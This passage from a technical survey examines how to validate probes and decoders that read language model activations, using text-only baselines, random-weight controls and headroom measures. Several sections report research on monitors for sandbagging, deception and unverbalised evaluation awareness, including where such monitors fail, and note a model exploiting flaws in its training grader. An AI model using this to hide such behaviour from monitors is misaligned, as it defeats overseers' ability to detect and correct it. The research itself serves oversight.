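Here T is the label, R is the activation, and c(R) is a reduced version of R, such as the word's identity alone. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated a positive gain for the transformer BERT in only five of eleven languages. Most words have one usual part of speech, so context can add little information.

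Control tasks measure a probe's capacity to memorise. Their main gap is that they cannot show when the real labels are predictable from a few words in the prompt. For example, a probe for evaluation awareness could be highly selective even if it detects only answer options in the prompt.

### A classifier that sees only the text

The direct way to close this gap is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a recipe for doing this with a probe that detects unsafe prompts. Each prompt becomes a list of word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF). A classifier of the same kind as the probe then learns one weight per word. Variants use pairs of words, sequences of three to five characters, or only the length of the prompt. All of these classifiers use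 the same training and test examples as the probe, and the best one serves as the baseline.

It matters to compare against the best predictor that doesn't use the model, because a weak baseline can reverse the conclusion. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested whether the activations of 22 models predict how strong the evidence behind a medical claim is. An ordinary TF-IDF classifier did better than the activations, and adding the activations to it helped in none of the 22 models. The activations did beat a classifier built from claim length, hedging and word frequency by 11.3 points, which on its own would have suggested that they carry a signal beyond the surface of the text.

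The floor also rises with the number of labels. For toxicity, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a text-only AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe trained on 5,000 examples should have to beat a text classifier trained on the same 5,000.

Some probes of a model's activations outperform reasonable text-only baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) decoded which capabilities a query calls for, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that activations were better than text overall for classifying reasoning steps in three models. The text classifier did slightly better only on the step of splitting a problem into parts, because models announce that step in stock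 phrases.

A probe that only matches the text floor doesn't settle whether the model represents the concept. The model may represent it even though the text alone also predicts it, in which case finding out requires a different dataset.

### The same network with random weights

Word counts omit information that a probe on activations can use, such as which words appear near each other. A network with the same architecture and random weights is a closer comparison, because it processes the same text but has not been trained.

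Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue for this control in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

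In an AI counterpart to the salmon study, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over tokens. Several of the directions along which the activations varied most were correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy on held-out sentences. The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because the probe uses real information, which comes from the text. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with bad reviews.

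Méloux and colleagues turn the control into a significance test. The researcher trains the same probe on B copies of the network with fresh random weights and counts the copies, m, that score at least as high as the trained network:

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

The researchers used 20 random copies as a baseline. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer passed the test against the baseline. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For the locations of places in Pythia-160M, the final layers passed. In that last case, the random copies kept the trained word embeddings, so the baseline included any geographic information already in those embeddings. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs recover seemingly interpretable features from random transformers.

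With only 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, about 0.048, and a single copy that matches the trained network raises p to 0.095. A layer that fails the test may still be better than nearly all random networks, and the advantage for sentiment did grow in the later layers. Twenty copies are also too few to correct for multiple tests, which was the problem in the salmon study. The standard correction for testing BERT's 12 layers lowers the threshold for p to about 0.004, which requires at least 239 copies.

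Accuracy alone can also hide the difference between a trained network and a random one. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. But selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy when each word is given a fixed random label, was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Individual words were harder to recognise from ELMo's second layer, so the probe there probably relied on something closer to grammar.

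### Removing the telltale words

The floors so far measure what the words could contribute. A researcher can also remove the telltale words and see whether the probe still works. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) did this for probes that monitor a model for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

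They also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. The AUROC on these models was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe was therefore barely better than chance when the text didn't reveal the behaviour, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after removing the most predictive words. If the probe had only lost its signal, the AUROC would have fallen to 0.5. Below 0.10, the probe still separates the groups but with the labels reversed, so the edited prompts must have contained some cue that the probe associated with the opposite label.

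A probe's performance may drop after filtering because the probe was counting words, or because the model used those words as evidence for a conclusion that it can no longer reach. If an evaluator deletes every hint of a test from a prompt, the model may stop recognising the test, and even a good probe would then have nothing to detect. The specially trained models avoid this difficulty, but training may have changed how they represent the behaviour. A probe that still performs well after filtering may also be relying on the telltale words. If the researcher only leaves their tokens out of the pooled activations, attention may already have copied their content to other tokens.

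### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Knowing that a probe beats its floor by 0.2 does not settle whether it recovered nearly everything available or only a small part. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds a ceiling, the score that the full input could support. Let T be the target, O the simple inputs and I the full input:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target for someone who knows O, and E averages it over all cases. The floor is therefore the R² of the best possible prediction from the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the same for the full input. The gap between them is the headroom. Garg then rescales the probe's R² to the share of the headroom that it recovers:

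U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

At U = 0 the probe predicts no better than the simple inputs do, and at U = 1 it recovers everything that could be learned from the input.

Garg tested this on small transformers in a task where both reference points have exact values. Each input lists the estimates and sampling variances σ² of 32 simulated studies of the same effect, and the transformer predicts the overall effect. The studies' true effects also vary, with a hidden variance τ², so the right weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²). To weight the studies well, the transformer must estimate τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target is the logarithm of the summed weights, and the simple inputs are the sampling variances alone.

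After training, Garg shifted the data so that sampling error, and no longer τ², was the main source of variance. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the transformer's prediction error rose at least twelvefold. The obvious reading is that the representation broke down. But the floor had moved from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47:

before: U = (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78

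after: U = (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82

The small rise is within the variation between training runs, so the fair conclusion is that the share did not fall. The probe recovered about the same share of the available information as before, but the data contained less of it. A researcher who subtracted the floor and ignored the ceiling would have seen the gain halve, from 0.63 to 0.31, and wrongly attributed the drop to the model.

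U can stay steady even if the model's predictions get worse after the shift. Before the shift, the model's error was within 3% of that of an ideal predictor that knows τ². Afterwards it was more than twice as large. Some of that gap may reflect the lost information, since the transformer has to estimate τ², but some may come from poor use of information that the activations still contain, and U does not distinguish between these causes.

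Headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose τ² lies between 0 and 0.5. If a study's sampling variance is 10, its weight lies between 0.095 and 0.1 whatever τ² is, so the simple inputs nearly fix the target and the floor rises toward the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. The other way is weak identification. Noisy studies scatter widely even when τ² is 0, so their scatter reveals little about it, and the ceiling falls toward the floor. Each mechanism has its own upper bound:

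headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

Z is the hidden quantity, here τ², and X is the extra evidence, here the estimates. L(O) is the fastest rate at which the target can change with Z, M is the most the target can change in total, and MI is the mutual information between X and Z given O. In the shifted data, the drop in the ceiling accounts for about four fifths of the drop in headroom.

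The floor can affect a raw score as much as the ceiling does. Garg also probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on sequencing depth, or how thoroughly a laboratory sequenced each cell. The raw R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth alone gave floors of 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

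### Four well-known claims against a text floor

Garg also revisited four influential claims about what language models represent. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. For the other three, the ceiling can't be estimated from the probe's training data, because locating a city from its name requires knowledge those data don't contain. Garg sets these ceilings to 1, which can only lower a positive U. The scores below are R² for places and accuracy for the rest.

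| Target | Simple inputs | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places (Llama-2-70B) | Spelling of the name | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places (Llama-2-70B) | Spelling of the name | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places (Llama-2-70B) | Spelling of the name | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear probe | Moves without flips | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, mine/theirs/empty, linear probe | Moves without flips | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
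| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | Wording | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | Wording | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

**Geography.** Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. Spelling alone predicts these coordinates surprisingly well because place names differ between regions and languages. For the world and the United States, the probes recover most of what spelling misses, so the claim of a world map holds up. In New York City, where many names include a borough or a number, the probe on the smaller Llama-2-7B scored 0.22, well below the score from spelling alone, so the evidence for a city map does not hold up.

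**Othello boards.** Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and reported in 2022 that it represents the board. In Othello, a new disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps, so tracking the board requires tracking flips. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc and when, but ignores flips. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares does worse than this floor, and a nonlinear one recovers only 45% of the headroom. When the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe recovers 92%. The transformer's activations therefore reflect the flips, and the evidence is strongest with the "mine" and "theirs" labels.

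**Truth.** In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported a direction that separates true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, the text classifier predicts truth from wording little better than chance. On comparisons of numbers, however, it scores 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on those shows little about the model. Testing on a different dataset is more informative. After training on number comparisons, the text classifier was at chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes were right 97% of the time. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the text classifier was wrong every time because the wording cues had reversed. The probe on Llama-2-13B was right only 7% of the time, which suggests that it had learned a similar cue. U does not apply when the floor is far below chance, so Garg compares these scores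 directly.

**User demographics.** Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A text classifier reaches 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations. The U of 0.27 for gender means little, because the headroom is only 0.08 and a two-point difference between probe and floor is a large share of it. Language models played the users and wrote the users' attributes into the conversations. The text classifier also relied partly on the style of the model playing the user, since its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested on those from Llama-2-Chat. The original result neither establishes nor rules out that the model has an internal picture of its user. A test would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the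 attribute.

### Who chooses the floor, and what a wrong ceiling does

The researcher chooses which simple inputs the floor uses, and this choice can change the conclusion. Garg's linear probe for black and white discs recovers 33% of the headroom when the floor uses only the square's position and the move number. The share falls to 24% when the floor also uses the most recent moves, and to −30% when it uses every placement. A researcher could therefore pick inputs to support or undermine a claimed discovery.

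Garg recommends fixing the target, the simple inputs and the full input before looking at the probe's scores. When no single floor is obviously right, Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich ones. The choice of floor sometimes makes little difference. For a model of molecules, U for one target stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 across four such floors.

Pimentel and colleagues' objection implies a deeper difficulty for language models. The prompt's text contains everything the model received, so a text floor measures how much a simple classifier can learn from that text, and a better classifier raises it. If a stronger classifier given the place names reached 0.75 instead of 0.61, U for world places would fall from 0.77 to 0.64. If the text classifier were another large language model, hardly any probe would beat it. A probe that beats a modest floor still shows that the model adds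 something, but that could be a fact learned in training or a computation on the prompt.

An underestimated ceiling also inflates U. In the task with simulated studies, Garg repeated the analysis with linear decoders only. The estimated ceiling was then 0.63, although the exact one is 0.82. The linear probe's R² of 0.60 gives U = 0.59/0.62, or 0.95, so the model appears to have recovered nearly everything. With the exact ceiling, U is 0.59/0.81, or 0.73.

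The ceiling for evaluation awareness, meaning how well a careful reader could identify tests from the prompts alone, is unknown and probably changes as tests become more realistic. Evaluators try to make their tests resemble ordinary use, and a perfect imitation would leave nothing in the prompt to recognise. If a probe scores lower on more realistic tests, the model may be worse at recognising them, or the prompts may contain less evidence that they are tests. Setting the ceiling to 1 would treat that missing evidence as a failure of the model. A text classifier trained and tested on the same prompts shows whether the obvious cues are gone, but not how much a careful reader could still infer.

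## Changing the decoder

A probe that beats a text-only classifier has found something in the activations that the classifier could not learn from the words, but that finding may depend on the kind of decoder used. To check, a researcher keeps the prompts, labels, layer and tokens fixed, reads the same activations with a different decoder and compares the results. Agreement is better evidence when the decoders make different assumptions, because they are less likely to make the same mistake.

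### What each decoder assumes and what it can add

| Decoder | What it assumes | What it can add of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | The property shifts the average activation | Any other difference between the two sets of prompts |
| Logistic regression | A flat boundary separates the cases | A large weight on a minor cue that happens to be reliable in the training data |
| Small nonlinear probe | Some curved boundary separates the cases | A computation that combines several pieces of information |
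| SAE features | Each activation is a sum of a few dictionary directions | The way the dictionary divides concepts, and the researcher's name for each feature |
| Vocabulary lens | A linear map turns the activation into scores for words | The researcher's choice of which words count |
| Question-answering decoder | A second language model can learn to read activations from examples | Its own knowledge, and hints in the question |
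| Natural language autoencoder | A short text can hold most of what the activation contains | Its own knowledge, and invented details |

Moving from a linear to a nonlinear probe sometimes makes almost no difference. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used both to identify which of five languages a text is in. Across six models, the average gap was less than one percentage point. In such cases, the linear result is better to report because it relies less on the decoder.

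Vocabulary lenses reuse the model's own output step. At the last layer, a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier activation, which only makes sense if the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), corrects for differences between layers. For each layer it estimates how a small change in the activation would change the last layer's activations, at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J, and the reading is

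scores = softmax(W · norm(J · activation))

where W is the model's output matrix, norm is its usual rescaling, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The lens ranks single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to longer phrases and includes a check that would suit other decoders too: keep the list of candidate answers fixed, swap in a different activation, and see whether the ranking changes. If it doesn't, the reading came from the list.

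Other lenses learn a translation from each layer to the model's final output. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) relays the observation that such a lens may show the model's eventual output while the layer still holds an intermediate step.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) train a copy of the model to answer questions about the original model's activations. They give the original model an instruction such as "be a pirate", followed by an ordinary question, and record its activations. From these activations, the copy learns to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". In some examples they withhold the activations from the instruction itself, since the copy could otherwise just read the instruction back. An OpenAI model wrote the questions and answers, 16,732 in all, so the decoder also learns to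 mention the kinds of things that model tends to mention. Later decoders of this type are called activation oracles.

### Why a more flexible decoder gives weaker evidence

Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 for formal prompts and −1 for informal ones, and another is 1 for multiple-choice prompts and −1 for the rest. A researcher labels a prompt positive when the two entries match. If all four combinations are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the entries is always right, even if the model never compares formality with format, because the probe makes the comparison itself.

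*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions do not remove this problem. The paper examines a standard test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher passes an activation through an invertible function, called an alignment map, and replaces some coordinates of the result with those from another input, then maps the result back and lets the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

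Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The main one is that different inputs always produce different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can work out the algorithm's intermediate result itself and pick an activation that makes the network give the required answer. (The other assumptions are that the inputs are countable, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.)

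The maps could also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, then describe one giving something to the other, and stop just before the receiver's name, which the model should predict. With an eight-layer map, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before training began. The smallest Pythia models, which never learn the task, also matched the algorithm. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

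The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. One algorithm in a simpler task stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear maps, probably because those maps were too small. Restricting every decoder to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem, since some networks seem to store information nonlinearly. A reasonable compromise is to report results for several decoders of increasing complexity. In the Pythia experiment, simpler maps began to succeed as training advanced, and that trend is more informative about the model than the largest map's perfect score.

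### Comparing scores as well as directions

Two linear decoders can be compared by the angle between their directions or by the scores they give to the same prompts. These comparisons can disagree. Let u and v be the directions and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together:

cosine similarity = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

correlation of scores = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

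Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second, with no correlation between the axes. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The covariance of their scores is 36 − 0.64 = 35.36, and each score has a variance of 36 + 0.64 = 36.64, so the correlation is 0.965. The directions are more than 90 degrees apart but rank prompts almost identically, because nearly all the variation lies on the first axis, where they have the same component.

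Similar directions can also produce conflicting scores. On the same activations, the directions (0.2, 0.98) and (−0.2, 0.98) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but their scores correlate at −0.61. A researcher who compared only directions would count the first pair as a disagreement and the second as a replication. The scores matter more for a claim about readings, and the directions matter more for steering.

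Score agreement also depends on the set of prompts. If new prompts varied equally on both axes, the correlation for the first pair would fall from 0.965 to −0.28, the same as the cosine.

Pettyjohn and colleagues found a similar mismatch in trained lenses for GPT-2 Small. They trained one lens with an unrestricted matrix and another whose matrix could differ from the identity in only 64 dimensions. At the final layer, the restricted lens's error was within 7% of the unrestricted lens's. But cutting the unrestricted matrix down to 64 dimensions after training raised its error by 54%, so the two lenses had learned different solutions. Their matrices only had to agree on activations that the model produces.

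A high correlation over all prompts can be misleading when the prompts fall into two groups. Suppose two decoders each separate test prompts from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.92, but their scores are unrelated within each group. If the groups are equal in size and the scores are normally distributed, the overall correlation is 0.5, entirely because of the gap between the groups. The researcher should therefore also compute the correlation within each group.

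Decoders that produce text need an extra step to convert their answers into numbers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to do this on models trained to hide a secret word. Scoring each candidate directly worked best when the possible answers were known in advance. For free text, the best measure of confidence was the agreement among twenty sampled answers.

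### Several concepts and several methods

High agreement on one concept leaves open whether the decoders measure that concept or something broader. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Here the traits are concepts and the methods are decoders. An invented example with two of each shows how to read the matrix:

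| | Testing, probe | Formality, probe | Testing, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, probe | 0.70 | | |
| Testing, verbal | 0.55 | 0.30 | |
| Formality, verbal | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria:

- Measures of the same concept by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Here they do, at 0.55 and 0.60.
- Those values should exceed the correlations between different concepts measured by different methods. They do, since these are 0.30 and 0.25.
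- They should also exceed the correlations between different concepts measured by the same method. They don't, because the probe's scores for testing and formality correlate at 0.70.
- The concepts should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods measure them. Checking this takes at least three concepts.

The two decoders' testing scores correlate at 0.55, but the probe's testing score correlates more strongly with its own formality score, at 0.70. Testing and formality may really be related, but their correlations are much lower when different decoders score them, which suggests that the probe adds something to both of its scores, such as sensitivity to prompt length.

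This pattern was common in the psychology that Campbell and Fiske reviewed. In one study, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. *Don't Ask* (2026) uses nearly the same design for language models, with the models' numerical ratings of themselves as one method and probes as the other. In four of six pairs of concepts, the correlation between the probes did not explain the correlation between the ratings, which was stronger or had the opposite sign. The ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus correlated more strongly with each other than the probes did, so the act of rating probably contributes to the correlation.

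Changing the decoder is a useful test only if the methods are independent, and independence is a matter of degree. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as reliability and agreement between very different ones as validity. Agreement between a difference of means and a logistic regression fitted to the same prompts is close to reliability.

### Decoders scored against a known state

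When decoders disagree, comparing their outputs cannot show which is right. Testing that requires a model whose internal state is known, at least approximately. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built one from Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they recognise an evaluation. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's written reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The symbol therefore labels each prompt independently of the prompt's source.

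Donnelly and colleagues tested whether ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens and 18 from activation oracles could predict from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear. All of these decoders were built on the original model without any information about the symbol. The table gives AUROC just before the model starts its reasoning. The contrast-prompt probe, from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, compares prompts that announce an evaluator with prompts that announce a real user. The best probe is a difference of means, fitted to reasoning that a judge model had labelled for evaluation awareness.

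| Prompts | Contrast-prompt probe | Best probe | Best lens readout | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No decoder is reliable across all four sets, and these medians are somewhat inflated because each "best" column reports the best of many candidates. The oracle's training contributed little. When Donnelly and colleagues switched that training off and again picked the best of the 18 readouts, the median was 0.580.

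How much this counts against the decoders depends on what the label measures. The symbol does follow the idea of an evaluation, since it appeared in fewer than 1% of answers when the system prompt denied that there was one. But it mostly reflects recognition of test-like questions. It correlated at 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions, and at −0.09 with remarks about an evaluator's intentions. A decoder that picked up suspicion about intentions would score badly here but could still be measuring something real. The extra training may also have moved the signal away from the location that decoders built on the original model read. The results are strong evidence that these decoders do not work without adaptation, but weaker evidence that the signal is absent.

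### Whether verbal descriptions go beyond the text

Verbal decoders are the most flexible because each contains a whole language model. Pan and colleagues reported that theirs beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 percentage points on questions such as which currency a country uses, where the decoder scored 86.9% and the probes 17.7%. But a decoder that can read "Italy" from an activation may answer "the euro" using what its language model learned in training.

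*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the same kind of question. On Llama 3, the decoder, trained by Pan and colleagues' method, was right 64% of the time, and so was the same language model given only the input text. On Ministral, the text alone did better, with 68% against the decoder's 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the verbal decoder's on most of the questions.

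Li and colleagues then looked for facts that only the model under study could have learned. They invented people, gave them attributes such as a country and a favourite food, and trained the model on their biographies. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, the verbal decoders often answered correctly. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, the answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched the facts the model had learned. With wholly invented people and attributes, the decoders scored zero.

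The activations contained information that the verbal decoders missed. In a follow-up with at most ten possible values per attribute, a linear probe was right 25% of the time, against 10% by chance, while the verbal decoders still scored zero. The comparison favours the probe, which only had to choose from a list. Even so, a verbal decoder's failure to name a concept is poor evidence that the concept is missing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes similar cases, in which an oracle fails to name a concept that is present in the activation.

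Verbal decoders sometimes recover facts that the text lacks. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to conceal a word. The decoder produced three different descriptions when the same prompt was run through three such models. A decoder that only reconstructed the prompt could not have produced these differences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a decoder can outperform a reader of the transcript only on secrets of this kind.

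Reading is harder to distinguish from inferring when the text contains faint clues. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B had to guess hidden attributes, such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. The descriptions therefore let the model use information that it did not report when it read the text directly. But the decoder that wrote them is also a language model and may have done some of the inference.

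### How far natural language autoencoders have been validated

A natural language autoencoder learns by rebuilding activations from text descriptions, so it needs no labelled answers, which removes one source of error. The activations rebuilt by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered this only slightly, so the information lies in their ordinary meaning rather than in a hidden code.

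A description can contain false statements even when it supports good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the input, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

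The researchers also tested whether a description identifies something the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, this worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

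Nobody can observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 is aware of being evaluated, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that awareness. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a description at any of 50 random tokens mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered this rate or left it unchanged on each of the eleven evaluations they tried. Steering the model toward or away from evaluation awareness moved the rate in the expected direction.

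These results support using the measure for comparisons, but they do not fully separate the model's contribution from the decoder's. A test prompt looks more like a test than an ordinary prompt does, and rewriting it to be realistic makes it look less like one, so a decoder that reconstructed the text and made its own judgment would show the same pattern. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but the decoder reads activations from the steered model's new responses, whose wording may still affect the result. Steering also adds an evaluation-awareness vector to the activations the decoder reads, so the decoder may simply be detecting that vector. A text-only baseline on the same transcripts would show how much the wording alone explains.

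The autoencoder's initial weights also matter. In an audit, the autoencoder helped agents discover that a model exploited known flaws in the system that had graded it during training. SAEs showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea behind them. The autoencoder's own training data did not mention the flaws, but the researchers had initialised it as a copy of the audited model, so its descriptions could draw on knowledge in its weights as well as on the activations.

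### Which tokens the decoder reads

Decoders often read different tokens, which can make them seem to differ in kind. On BBH, the contrast-prompt probe's AUROC dropped from 0.931 just before the model's reasoning to 0.427 at the start of that reasoning. Comparing the probe at one position with an oracle at the other would therefore mix the effect of position with the effect of the decoder.

A 2026 experiment on deception probes shows that pooling can even reverse the effect of a change in the data. The researcher trained probes on role-played dialogue and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses, some of which were deliberate underperformance. Each response appeared in its original form and as a fixed sentence that stated the same answer. One probe used activations averaged over the whole response, and the other used only the last four tokens. These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

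| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence raised the AUROC by 0.207 under one rule and lowered it by 0.192 under the other. On the original responses, the probe that averaged all tokens mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive, while the probe that used the last four tokens did slightly better than chance. The result comes from one small model and one template, and the template also removed the reasoning in the original responses. The result does not show which feature of the text the probes responded to, but it does show that a deception probe's reported AUROC is incomplete without the pooling rule.

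Sampling tokens causes a related problem for verbal decoders. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure of evaluation awareness was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because the responses were thousands of tokens long and a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed the mention.

### When decoders agree for the same wrong reason

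BBH is the only set in Donnelly and colleagues' comparison on which all four decoders in the table score above 0.7. The four come from three families of decoder, but any of them could score well on BBH just by responding to the type of prompt. Every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The contrast-prompt probe, the best of the four on BBH, scores at or below chance on the other three sets.

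Training on flawed labels makes this worse, because probes of every kind can learn the same cue, such as answer options. A researcher who uses those labels to select an SAE feature will probably pick one that responds to the cue. A verbal decoder has the same problem if its training examples contain the same mistake.

Combining decoders doesn't help if they make the same errors. Suppose three decoders are each right on 80% of prompts. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but if they all fail on the same prompts, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. The errors then look like the most certain answers, because all three decoders agree on them.

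Some shared cues are easy to find. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. A researcher can also add a suspected cue, such as multiple-choice format, to the multitrait-multimethod matrix as another concept. But if format and testing always occur together in the data, their scores will agree under every decoder, so the matrix cannot separate them.

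## Changing the labels and the contrast prompts

Decoders that use the same labels and contrast prompts can make the same mistakes, so the next check is to keep the decoder fixed and change the labels or the prompts.

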